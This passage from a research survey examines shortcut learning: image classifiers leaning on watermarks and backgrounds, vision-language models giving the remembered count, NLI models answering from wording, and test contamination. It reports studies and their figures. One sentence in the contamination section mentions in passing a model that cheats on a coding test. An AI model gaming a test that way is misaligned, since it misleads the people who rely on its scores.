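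Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's advantage to its more diverse training collection. This is plausible, but their experiments compared whole collections and did not vary diversity alone. The experiments also tested performance on unfamiliar pictures in general rather than reliance on proxies. A model can recognise sketches well and still depend on a proxy that is as common on the web as in ImageNet.

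### The watermark on the cartons

Many of the training pictures for "carton", one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle that names a carton factory or someone to contact there. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) that networks used the watermark as a sign of a carton. None of the carton pictures in ImageNet's test data have it, which may explain why ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of them, compared with 76% of pictures overall.

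Li and colleagues made a conflict test by laying a transparent watermark over every ImageNet test picture. The watermark was the Chinese word for "shortcut" instead of a factory's name, but the networks still responded to it. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points.

| Network | Pretraining pictures | Overall accuracy lost (points) | Carton accuracy gained (points) |
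|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million (ImageNet) | 26.7 | 40 |
| MAE, large transformer | 1.3 million (ImageNet) | 3.5 | 30 |
| CLIP, medium transformer | 400 million (LAION) | 4.9 | 12 |
| CLIP, large transformer | 2 billion (LAION) | 3.6 | 16 |
| SWAG, large transformer | 3.6 billion (Instagram) | 3.1 | 18 |

The last two columns measure different things. A watermark covers part of the picture, so some of the accuracy would be lost even if a model did not rely on the proxy. MAE, trained only on ImageNet, lost as little accuracy as models trained on billions of pictures. The gain on cartons is a more direct sign of the proxy, and it was smaller for the web-trained models than for MAE but still present. ImageNet has only 50 test pictures per category, so the difference between 12 and 16 points is two pictures, too few to show whether training on 2 billion examples is worse than training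 on 400 million.

The CLIP models in the table were not fine-tuned on ImageNet, so they must have learned to associate watermarks with cartons elsewhere. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION too. Factories advertise cartons online with watermarked photographs, and a larger sample of the web includes more of those advertisements. Halevy and colleagues hoped that a big enough collection would include the exceptions. LAION partly fulfils that hope, since it no doubt has many plain cartons, but it would also need enough watermarked pictures of other things to make the watermark useless as a clue.

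The repainted version of ImageNet did not solve this problem either. A ResNet-50 trained on it gained 52 points on cartons when Li and colleagues added the watermark, compared with 40 for the ordinary network. Removing texture as a clue seems to have made the network rely more on the watermark in that category, although it lost less accuracy overall than the ordinary network did. The paper's title refers to this pattern, in which fixing one shortcut strengthens another.

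### Animals in unusual places

Backgrounds are a much more common proxy than watermarks. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a test called CounterAnimal from photographs on iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. They labelled the backgrounds by hand and measured how well a small CLIP model, trained on LAION-400M, recognised each animal on each background. They kept the animals for which accuracy varied by more than 5 percentage points. For each one, photographs with the background where the model did best went into an easy group, and those with the background where it did worst went into a hard group. The test covers 45 animals and about 13,000 photographs. The small model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass.

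The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy other CLIP models lost between the easy and hard groups. DataComp-1B and DFN-2B are collections filtered to remove poor pictures and captions.

| Network | LAION-400M | LAION-2B | DataComp-1B (filtered) | DFN-2B (filtered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (smaller) | 20.9 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
| ViT-L/14 (larger) | 17.6 | 16.0 | 9.4 | 10.2 |

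Five times as much LAION data reduced the accuracy loss by less than 2 points. That may overstate the benefit, because the test pictures were chosen using a LAION-400M model. Training on DataComp-1B gave considerably better results with half as many pictures as LAION-2B. Larger models also did better. On LAION-2B, the loss fell from 20.0 points for the smaller network in the table to 10.6 for the largest Wang and colleagues tested. More accurate models have less room to lose accuracy, but the team reports that its findings also hold for effective robustness.

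ImageNet-trained networks lost less than most CLIP models, and one of them, a ViT-B/16, lost only 10.0 points. This is partly because CounterAnimal collects one CLIP model's failures, which tend to be hard for other models that share its training data. Some earlier tests on which CLIP had looked strong favoured it in the same way, including one made entirely of pictures that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. CounterAnimal still shows that web-trained models have weaknesses of their own that the older tests missed.

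Wang and colleagues also proved, for a simplified linear version of CLIP, that training aligns captions with backgrounds when the two are strongly linked and the background is prominent enough. In an experiment with coloured backgrounds that matched the object 80% of the time, fine-tuning on captions gave no more protection than fine-tuning on labels, even when the captions named the colour. This fits Fang and colleagues' finding that captions did not make CLIP robust.

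It is less certain that the background causes most of the extra errors on CounterAnimal. A flamingo photographed against the sky is probably flying, so its pose differs too. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, estimated the background's share for one CLIP model. They grouped the parts of each picture into regions, blocked one region at a time and measured how much the match with the chosen label weakened. They counted an error as background-driven if the important regions lay mainly outside the animal. The model got 32.1% of the easy group and 46.6% of the hard group wrong, but only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors were background-driven. By that estimate, backgrounds explain about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

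This probably understates the background's influence. The method identifies what supports the chosen label, which can differ from what made the model choose it over a similar one. A spotted cat's body supports "jaguar" and "cheetah" almost equally, so open grassland might lead the model to choose "cheetah" even though most of the support for that label comes from the cat. Agarwal and colleagues would attribute that error to the animal.

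They also ran a more controlled test, using an image-editing model to place objects from 33 categories in 20 settings. Accuracy was an average of 24 points lower on the edited images than on the original photographs. Among three CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, accuracy rose only from 59.7% for the smallest to 61.6% for the largest, and the share of errors driven by the background stayed between 16% and 18%. That share roughly doubled when the researchers shrank the objects.

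Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, found a similar effect of object size. In typical ImageNet photographs, the object sits near the centre and fills about half the picture. They pasted objects at smaller sizes onto backgrounds from random photographs, then compared an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with a transformer pretrained with CLIP and fine-tuned on ImageNet. On ordinary pictures, the transformer scored 81.9% and ResNet-50 76.1%. When the object was centred on a random background and filled a quarter of the picture, both scored about 46%. When it filled one sixteenth, the transformer scored 7.2% and ResNet-50 8.7%. In this comparison, CLIP pretraining, a newer architecture and better average accuracy brought no improvement when the background didn't match the object.

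*From What to How* (2025) identified more than 220 ways CLIP models go wrong, including being misled by visual cues, words printed in the picture and ambiguous names such as "crane". Larger CLIP models were consistently better at telling the true category from these distractors.

### Two proxies at once

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) is the largest study of the question. It covers 194 public models from 16 families, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. The models were trained on 24 datasets of 13 million to 12.8 billion samples. The researchers measured each model's accuracy on ImageNet and its worst-group accuracy on two conflict tests. In CelebA, gender is a proxy for blond hair. UrbanCars has two proxies.

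Li and colleagues built UrbanCars by the same method as Waterbirds. Each picture has a car pasted in the centre, a scene behind it and another object to its right. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. The scene is also urban or rural (an alley or a forest road, for example), as is the object (a fire hydrant or a cow), which gives eight groups. Sarridis and colleagues used zero-shot classification, with no training on UrbanCars, so any link between trucks and cows had to come from the models' web pretraining.

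The table gives rank correlations between size and accuracy across the 194 models. A value of 1 would mean that larger models are always more accurate, and 0 would mean that the rankings by size and by accuracy are unrelated.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group (one proxy) | UrbanCars worst group (two proxies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Data size | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

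ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of accuracy on the harder UrbanCars test. Three models that scored between 83.0% and 85.0% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars.

Larger models often have more training data and newer designs, so these correlations may not reflect size alone. The team therefore took 11 sets of models that differed only in size and compared every pair within each set, 26 pairs in all. The larger model gained an average of 2.63 points on ImageNet and did better in 25 of the 26 comparisons. On CelebA's worst group, it lost an average of 0.56 points. On UrbanCars, it lost an average of 4.22 points, although it did better in 12 comparisons, worse in 13 and the same in one.

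The loss on UrbanCars is too uncertain to show that larger models are worse. Individual changes ranged from a gain of 35 points to a loss of 48, so the average has a standard error of nearly 5 points, which is more than the loss itself. That estimate also assumes the 26 comparisons are independent, but one poor model can appear in three of them. Nine comparisons come from two related families, SigLIP and SigLIP2, and average a loss of 14.9 points, while the other 17 average a gain of about 1.5. A safer conclusion is that increasing model size nearly always improved the ImageNet score but had no dependable effect on the worst group, which is a hidden failure by the definition used for the cows and camels.

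The correlation of 0.05 also depends somewhat on the test captions. When Sarridis and colleagues replaced their captions with 80 standard templates, it rose to 0.19, which is weak but, with 194 models, probably real. The correlation for data size rose to 0.49. Worst-group accuracy has a further weakness in a two-way task like this, because a model that answered "truck" too readily would do badly on some group of city cars even if it ignored the scene and the cow.

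CelebA and UrbanCars differ in the kind of pictures they contain as well as in the number of proxies. CelebA consists of real portraits, while UrbanCars consists of pasted composites, which look unlike most photographs on the web. The best evidence that multiple proxies matter therefore comes from comparisons within UrbanCars, where every picture is a composite. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when scene and object both matched the car, 0.49 when only the scene conflicted, 0.25 when only the object did, and 0.16 when both did. The correlation between data size and accuracy stayed between 0.50 and 0.61.

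These figures help to reconcile the UrbanCars and CounterAnimal results. Larger models did better in both when only the background was misleading, but the second object in UrbanCars weakened their advantage. Perhaps a cow is harder to ignore than a field because captions often name the animals in a picture, though the study didn't test this.

As with Waterbirds, the surroundings seem to cause more of the difficulty than the objects themselves. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used a separate program to cut out individual objects before classifying them. Accuracy on UrbanCars reached up to 100%, but this depends on choosing the right object to keep.

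### More data or better data

The correlation with data size spans datasets from one million to billions of pictures, and models trained on some of the smallest can barely recognise anything. CommonPool, an unfiltered web collection released in four sizes, shows at which sizes the improvement happens. The table gives the average results at each size for the models that Sarridis and colleagues tested.

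| CommonPool samples | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 million | 3.8% | 44.4% | 21.2% |
| 128 million | 23.8% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| 1 billion | 54.0% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| 12.8 billion | 74.7% | 82.1% | 60.8% |

Up to a billion samples, the UrbanCars score rose along with general competence. Increasing the data nearly 13-fold from there added about 21 points on ImageNet and 29 on CelebA's worst group, but did not raise the UrbanCars score. The averages may mix architectures, so they can't isolate the effect of data size exactly, but they suggest that the same growth in data can reduce reliance on one proxy while only hiding reliance on others.

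Sarridis and colleagues put more weight on curation, the selection of better pictures and captions. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated set, averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars' worst group. Models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, a set of about the same size that the study classes as unfiltered, averaged 54.1%. The paper attributes the gap of almost 25 points to curation alone.

The comparison doesn't fully support that, because the averages cover different architectures. The DFNDR-2B figure is close to the 80.1% average of a single model family, MobileCLIP2, which the same researchers introduced along with the dataset. The family's design and training method could account for part of the gap. Curation looks less helpful in other comparisons from the study. MetaCLIP2-2.5B, which is also curated and about the same size, averaged 49.7%, below the unfiltered set. DataComp-1B, a filtered counterpart of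 the billion-sample CommonPool, averaged 62.0%, the same as CommonPool. But DataComp-1B led by 28 points on CelebA and also did well on CounterAnimal.

Knowing that a dataset was curated may not be enough to predict what will happen to a particular proxy. DataComp's filter keeps pictures that an existing CLIP model scores as matching their captions well. This removes mislabelled and meaningless pairs, which should help a model learn what a truck looks like. But a picture of a truck beside a cow on a country road matches the caption "a truck", so the filter should keep it, and filtering doesn't add more pictures of trucks in alleys. The repainted ImageNet was curated differently, as its makers had identified the proxy and changed the pictures to break its link with the category.

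## Vision-language models that count from memory

A vision-language model joins a vision encoder to a language model. The encoder, often a CLIP-type network, turns the picture into lists of numbers, and the language model uses these and the question to write an answer. Developers have usually pretrained the language model on a vast amount of text, which contains many facts such as that dogs have four legs. The system can use these facts as a proxy for counting. Once it has recognised a dog, it can answer "four" when asked how many legs the dog has, without counting them, and it will nearly always be right.

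*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) presents a conflict test for this proxy that uses pictures of familiar things with one detail changed, such as a bird with three legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes.

### Three-legged birds and four-stripe logos

To make the animal pictures, the team asked OpenAI's o4-mini for a list of 100 well-known animals. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash drew each one from the side and then added a leg. The researchers checked the results by hand and kept one clear picture per animal, which left 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They also used image generators to make the altered shoe and car logos, but the generators had a similar weakness, and Gemini often drew the usual four rings when asked for an Audi badge with five. For the other tasks, the team wrote code that changed a single element, for example by adding a stripe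 to a flag or removing a chess piece. Reviewers rejected any generated picture that was poor or open to debate.

The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Five leading models of early 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) correctly answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures. On the altered pictures, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and they gave the remembered answer 75.70% of the time.

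| Task | Correct | Remembered answer | Share of errors that match the remembered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal legs | 2.1% | 94.1% | 96% |
| Logos | 6.1% | 93.0% | 99% |
| Flags | 9.3% | 88.9% | 98% |
| Chess pieces | 26.3% | 67.9% | 92% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3% | 93.5% | 96% |
| Patterned grids | 22.4% | 43.5% | 56% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% | 49.1% | (yes-or-no questions) |

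The illusions raise the average accuracy, which is 11.4% without them, because guessing gets half of them right. Vo and colleagues invented the grids, so no model could have memorised them. The "remembered" answer for a grid is instead the one that fits the surrounding cells.

The team also showed the animal pictures briefly to 78 people. People who saw an altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 93.75% of the time. At 0.2 seconds, accuracy fell to 50%, and 34% of answers were the animal's usual number of legs. People evidently also rely on memory when they barely have time to look.

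### Why more data can discourage looking

Suppose one dog picture in 1,000 shows a dog with five legs, and a model miscounts 5% of the time, always mistaking four legs for five or five for four. Among 100,000 pictures, 100 show five legs, and the model counts five in 95 of those. It also counts five in 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary pictures. So a count of five is wrong 98% of the time, usually because of something like a tail or a second dog. The best policy is to always answer "four", which is right 99.9% of the time, while trusting the count is right only 95% of the time. Trusting the count is better only if the model miscounts fewer than one picture in 1,000.

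As with the cows and camels, more examples of the same kind don't change this, because five-legged dogs stay just as rare. A larger model can store facts about more subjects, so it can answer more questions without looking at the image. But it may also count more accurately, which would make the failure less likely. Scale could therefore cause the failure, but this argument doesn't establish that it does.

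### Remembering or miscounting

In the five counting tasks with familiar subjects, 96% of the errors matched the remembered answer. This suggests that the models aren't simply bad at counting, which should spread their errors over several numbers. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of the alterations changed the count by one. A model that tried to count a dog's five legs and missed one would also answer "four".

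*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by including larger changes, such as a giraffe with five heads, and by keeping most counts small. Each of its 554 pairs has an ordinary picture and an altered one. When 16 models wrote their own answers about the altered pictures, 46.8% of the answers were right and 39.3% gave the usual count, which accounts for 74% of the errors. Plain miscounting would be unlikely to produce the usual count so often.

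Poor counting still plays a part. In a multiple-choice version of the test, accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. The background experiment by Vo and colleagues also supports this. They cut objects out of their photographs and removed or changed the surroundings in the drawings. Accuracy rose by 21.09 percentage points, to 38.14%, and remembered answers fell by 40.58 points. In net terms, only about half of the lost remembered answers were replaced by correct ones, and the rest by other wrong numbers. Backgrounds mislead image classifiers about what an object is, but here they seem to help the model recognise the subject and so recall the usual number.

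Some evidence suggests that the missing information reaches the language model. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of one small model's vision encoder, and it distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.26% accuracy. Yet the complete model answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged mammals. This resembles the Waterbirds networks, which had learned what the birds look like but gave the background more weight. However, the classifier may also have used a shortcut, because the five-legged pictures had gone through an extra round of editing that could leave traces.

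Alzahrani and colleagues tried to make models use the information by increasing attention to the relevant parts. This raised accuracy by only 3.3 points, even with the best of 12 settings chosen for each model.

Rewording a question can also change a model's answer, even when the meaning and the picture stay the same. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) gives ten examples. In one, the model assigned the wrong word, "nose", a probability of 0.998 with the original caption. Rewording the caption lowered this to 0.148, and the model switched to the right answer, "face". The examples were selected, so they don't indicate how often this happens.

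### Larger models, longer reasoning and training to count

Vo and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger model in each of two families.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Correct | Remembered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 12 | 12.2% | 59.0% |
| Pixtral Large | 124 | 13.6% | 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7 | 16.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72 | 13.9% | 67.9% |

The larger models gave the remembered answer about 1.26 times as often as the smaller ones. The paper describes this as a trace of inverse scaling, but accuracy rose slightly in one family and fell slightly in the other. The remembered answer mostly replaced other wrong answers. This is consistent with the idea that larger models have memorized more of the usual counts, although two pairs of models are limited evidence.

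As the models reasoned longer, their accuracy rose to about 40% and then declined, as it also does in some text tasks, while remembered answers kept getting rarer. The decline doesn't prove that long reasoning lowers accuracy, because the models chose how long to reason and may have reasoned longest about the hardest pictures. On 36.1% of questions, o3 did no reasoning, and o4-mini used tools to crop or enlarge the picture on fewer than a third of questions. It scored 51.59% when it used the tools, but having them raised its overall score by only 1.9 points.

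Training models to count made a bigger difference. Three models trained to point at objects averaged 36.02%, and they gave remembered answers less than half as often as the five leading models. One of them, Moondream-2B, got 74.4% of the animal questions right with only 2 billion parameters. Molmo-72B reached 90.11% on animals when it pointed, but over all the tasks it did slightly worse than a Molmo model a tenth of its size. The kind of training evidently mattered more than model size here. Training to point probably helped because knowing that dogs have four legs doesn't tell a model where the legs are in a particular picture, so it can't learn to point from memory.

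### Misleading patterns in ordinary photographs

Pictures of five-legged dogs are an artificial test, and a model might fail it while handling real photographs well. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* tested GPT-4o on 55,911 multiple-choice questions about real photographs and collected the 11,225 it got wrong. GPT-4o then picked out 1,717 errors that a misleading feature might explain, and human reviewers kept 194 of them. In one, a person is walking with ski poles and the model says they are skiing.

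For each case, the team generated ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept the case if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more, which left 124 patterns.

On the original photographs, all 15 models in the study scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing. This is partly because the study used only photographs that GPT-4o had already got wrong. The generated pictures are a somewhat fairer test. On those with the misleading feature, the models scored between 23.4% and 51.5%, compared with 64.0% to 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 scored higher than the 11-billion-parameter version on ordinary questions (78.2% to 73.1%) but lower on the misleading pictures (38.1% to 42.6%).

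The team then fine-tuned two models on generated pictures for some of the patterns and tested them on original photographs of patterns they had not trained on.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | New misleading patterns | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Nothing | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| | Misleading pictures | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| | Misleading and ordinary pictures | 64.8% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | Nothing | 41.6% | 73.4% |
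| | Misleading pictures | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| | Misleading and ordinary pictures | 71.2% | 64.7% |

Each test of the new patterns used only about 25 photographs, but gains of around 40 points are too large to attribute to chance. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* suggests that the models learned to use the whole scene. The loss on ordinary questions would then be the same tradeoff as in the cow and camel example. The models may instead have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, in which case fine-tuning partly replaced one shortcut with another. Avoiding the obvious answer works on training pictures chosen because that answer is wrong, but it would also lower scores on ordinary questions.

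### Models of 2026

The failure has shrunk somewhat since Vo and colleagues first reported it, but it remained large in the 2026 models researchers have tested. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 30.72% on the original test. It got 84.7% right on chess pieces and 4.8% right on animal legs. The chess pieces accounted for more than half of its gain over the average of the five earlier models.

*CounterCount* covers newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. On multiple-choice questions, its 16 models averaged 91.6% for ordinary pictures and 49.5% for altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The 49.5% can't be compared directly with the earlier 17.05%, because many of the changes in *CounterCount* are easier to see. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters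 scored highest on altered pictures, at 64.6%.

Models gave the usual count for about two thirds of the pictures from which the team had removed parts, compared with 22% to 36% of those to which it had added parts. This would matter to anyone using such a model to check products for missing parts.

Larger models did better on altered pictures in every open family that Alzahrani and colleagues tested except Gemma 3. Larger Gemma 3 models were less accurate and gave the usual count more often. The families in which size increased reliance on memory, Pixtral, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, all date from 2024 or early 2025. Newer training methods may have changed the effect of size, but no experiment has isolated this.

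Alzahrani and colleagues ran their main test with reasoning switched off. Switching it on in four open models added 3.8 points on average, and telling all 16 models that some pictures had been altered added 4.3. They didn't test the two closed models with reasoning, so those may do better in normal use.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with prompts that stated the usual fact before asking about the picture. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on original pictures to 46.7% on altered ones. Crops and enlargements of the relevant part helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but did little for several open models or made them less accurate.

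There is little evidence on the strongest recent models. In an informal check, *Testing Gemini 3 Pro*, Batra (2025) found that the model counted correctly in all four of his altered drawings. One was a crude six-legged cat with the words "Count carefully!" underneath. Four drawings are too few to support a conclusion. Roboflow's *Vision Evals*, a vendor's ranking from November 2026, puts a version of Gemini 4 first in counting, but its counting test doesn't use altered objects, so it can't distinguish counting what is in the image from recalling the usual number.

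## Language models that answer from wording

Language models can also answer text-only questions correctly without doing the intended task, by relying on how people phrase things. Researchers have studied this most closely in *natural language inference*, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. If two dogs are running through a field, it follows that there are animals outdoors (entailment). The dogs might be running to catch a stick (neutral), but they can't be sitting on a couch (contradiction).

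Online crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in the large training sets for this task, SNLI and its more varied successor MultiNLI (MNLI). For each premise, a worker wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. The correct label depends on the premise, but the classifier still chose it for 67.0% of SNLI items and about 53% of MNLI items. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%.

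### How the writers gave the answer away

The classifier was using *annotation artefacts*, which are patterns that the workers' writing habits left in the data. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks while talking to two men on a loading dock. The contradictory hypothesis adds a negation: "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." The neutral one adds a purpose, that she is helping to provide for her family. The entailed one is vaguer than the premise, with "at least three people" on the dock. Length was also a clue, since the median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had nine words, while 60% of entailed hypotheses had seven or fewer. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their example was the dogs in the field, and "animal" and "outdoors" became typical words in entailed hypotheses.

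Collecting more hypotheses in the same way repeats the same wording patterns. In MNLI, which has about 393,000 training pairs, the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high when an item contains "never", according to *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026). The paper also cites earlier work in which such links became stronger as datasets grew. Replacing the workers with language models doesn't help much. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could also label hypotheses from language models without seeing the premise. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, so the models' outputs probably share some patterns.

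Gururangan and colleagues tested how much full systems benefited from the artefacts by splitting the test items into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and hard ones. The best of three systems scored 87.6% on the easy MNLI items and 64.1% on the hard ones. Deleting the easy items from the training data can create new artefacts. If a team removed every contradiction that contains "no", the remaining items with that word would be entailed or neutral, so the word would become a clue for those labels instead.

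### A test made of shared words

A system that reads both sentences can use another proxy, the number of words they share. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", and every important word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. If the premise is instead "The actor was paid by the judge", the hypothesis shares the same words with it but doesn't follow. A system that only checks for shared words will answer "entailment" both times.

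In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a conflict test called HANS from such pairs. They wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 pairs from each. Half of the pairs are entailments and half are not, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The test covers three versions of the shared-words rule. The table shows the results for BERT, a pretrained language model that they fine-tuned on MNLI.

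| Rule: a premise entails... | Pair on which the rule fails | BERT's accuracy where the rule is right | Where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| any complete clause or phrase in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

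BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test, but on HANS it nearly always answered "entailment". Crowd workers also found HANS hard, averaging 76%, but they did about equally well on entailments and non-entailments, so their mistakes probably had different causes from BERT's.

When a pair swapped subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", BERT was right 0% of the time. Earlier research had shown that BERT can match verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore blamed the training set more than the model. Like the Waterbirds networks, BERT seems to have had the information it needed but given it too little weight.

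Few training examples in MNLI would have taught a model to abandon the shared-words rule. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training pairs that supported the rule and 261 that contradicted it. Even those 261 were weak evidence against it, because 133 of them had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis ("I don't care" / "I care"). A model could learn a separate rule about negation for these and keep the shared-words rule for everything else.

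### What larger pretrained models learned from exceptions

Larger models with more pretraining did better on HANS. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) compared BERT with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but learned from ten times as much text. They also tested the models on PAWS, a conflict test for the different task of deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. PAWS includes pairs with the same words but different meanings, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

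| Model | Pretraining text | MNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pretraining | none | 67.9% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base (110 million parameters) | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large (340 million parameters) | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% | 39.5% |

Model size and pretraining data both improved scores on HANS. Tu and colleagues found that the improvement depended on exceptions in the fine-tuning data, pairs in which the hypothesis shares many words with the premise but doesn't follow from it. The improvement therefore doesn't show that pretraining had taught the models what entailment is. They counted 727 non-entailed pairs in MNLI in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, about 0.2% of the training set. They then ranked the non-entailed pairs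 by word overlap and removed them from the top down. Once 6.4% were gone, most pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause this drop. The removed pairs must have included many with high but incomplete overlap, so the models were probably learning from those too.

Pretraining therefore made the models better at learning from rare exceptions, though they still needed exceptions to learn from. The models also applied what they learned to new sentences, whereas large bird classifiers had tended to memorise their exceptions.

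It also did little for PAWS, where every model stayed below 50%. The models had trained on Quora question pairs that included 247 exceptions of this kind, apparently too few. PAWS questions average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 for HANS sentences, and the differences between paired questions are subtler. When the researchers trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each test, all the models soon reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. A model evidently needs more exceptions when the intended concept is harder.

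Longer fine-tuning also helped. BERT's score on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its score on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. An earlier study that stopped sooner measured 53.8% for BERT-base on HANS, compared with 62.5% in the later one. If a developer ends training when the ordinary score stops improving, the model may not yet have learned from the exceptions.

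Small models of this type still use the old proxies. Ravuru and Srivastava removed suspected cues from MNLI items without changing the correct answer, then checked whether the model's prediction changed. They confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten cues and RoBERTa on six. The contradiction cues that misled BERT did not affect RoBERTa. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), the fine-tuned baseline models answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS items. Half the items are non-entailments, so the models got at most about 11% of those right.

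### When a test enters the training data

A model can pass a conflict test because it has trained on the test or on very similar items. McCoy and colleagues deliberately produced this effect by adding 30,000 pairs to MNLI, made from the same 30 templates as HANS but without repeating any HANS item. BERT's score on HANS rose to 100%.

They then repeated the experiment with some templates left out of the training data and tested BERT on those. Some of the learning carried over, and accuracy on swapped subjects and objects rose from 0% to 100%. But on passive sentences that do entail the hypothesis, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" / "The tourists supported the authors", accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. The added data still included passive sentences that did *not* entail the hypothesis, so BERT had probably learned to answer "no" whenever the premise was passive. Results from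 the complete HANS test alone would have suggested that the shortcut was gone.

This can also happen by accident, because developers collect pretraining text from the web, where public tests and their answers may have been available for years. Researchers call the presence of test items in training data *contamination*. Unlike a model that cheats on a coding test, a contaminated model can score well without doing anything unusual during the test.

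Contamination can also look like a benefit of model size. Suppose two models would each get 40% of a conflict test right if it were new to them, but the smaller one has memorised half of the items and the larger one 80%. They will score 70% and 88%, and the larger model will seem better at overcoming the shortcut. The assumption that larger models memorise more is realistic. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) found that larger models were better at predicting the next word in passages from *Alice in Wonderland*, and that the relationship was close enough to estimate a model's size from its memorisation of popular texts.

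### Current models on old and new sentences

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026), Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried to separate the effects of contamination and shortcuts in eight large language models. They deleted every noun from the test items, which leaves many of them impossible for people to label, and measured how much of each model's above-chance accuracy remained. The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, for example, scored 89.3% on intact MNLI items. Without the nouns, it kept 70% of its above-chance accuracy, for a score of about 72%.

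The study compared MNLI with ANLI, a dataset whose writers had tried to fool strong models and so left fewer clues in the hypotheses. It also used 316 new items based on Wikipedia sentences written after 1 September 2026. Some of their hypotheses followed MNLI's instructions and examples, and the others avoided its best-known clues. Another 52 items paired sentences from different versions of new articles. None of the eight models could have trained on these items. The table shows the share of above-chance accuracy that five of the models kept without nouns.

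| Model | MNLI | ANLI | New items, MNLI style | New items, without clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
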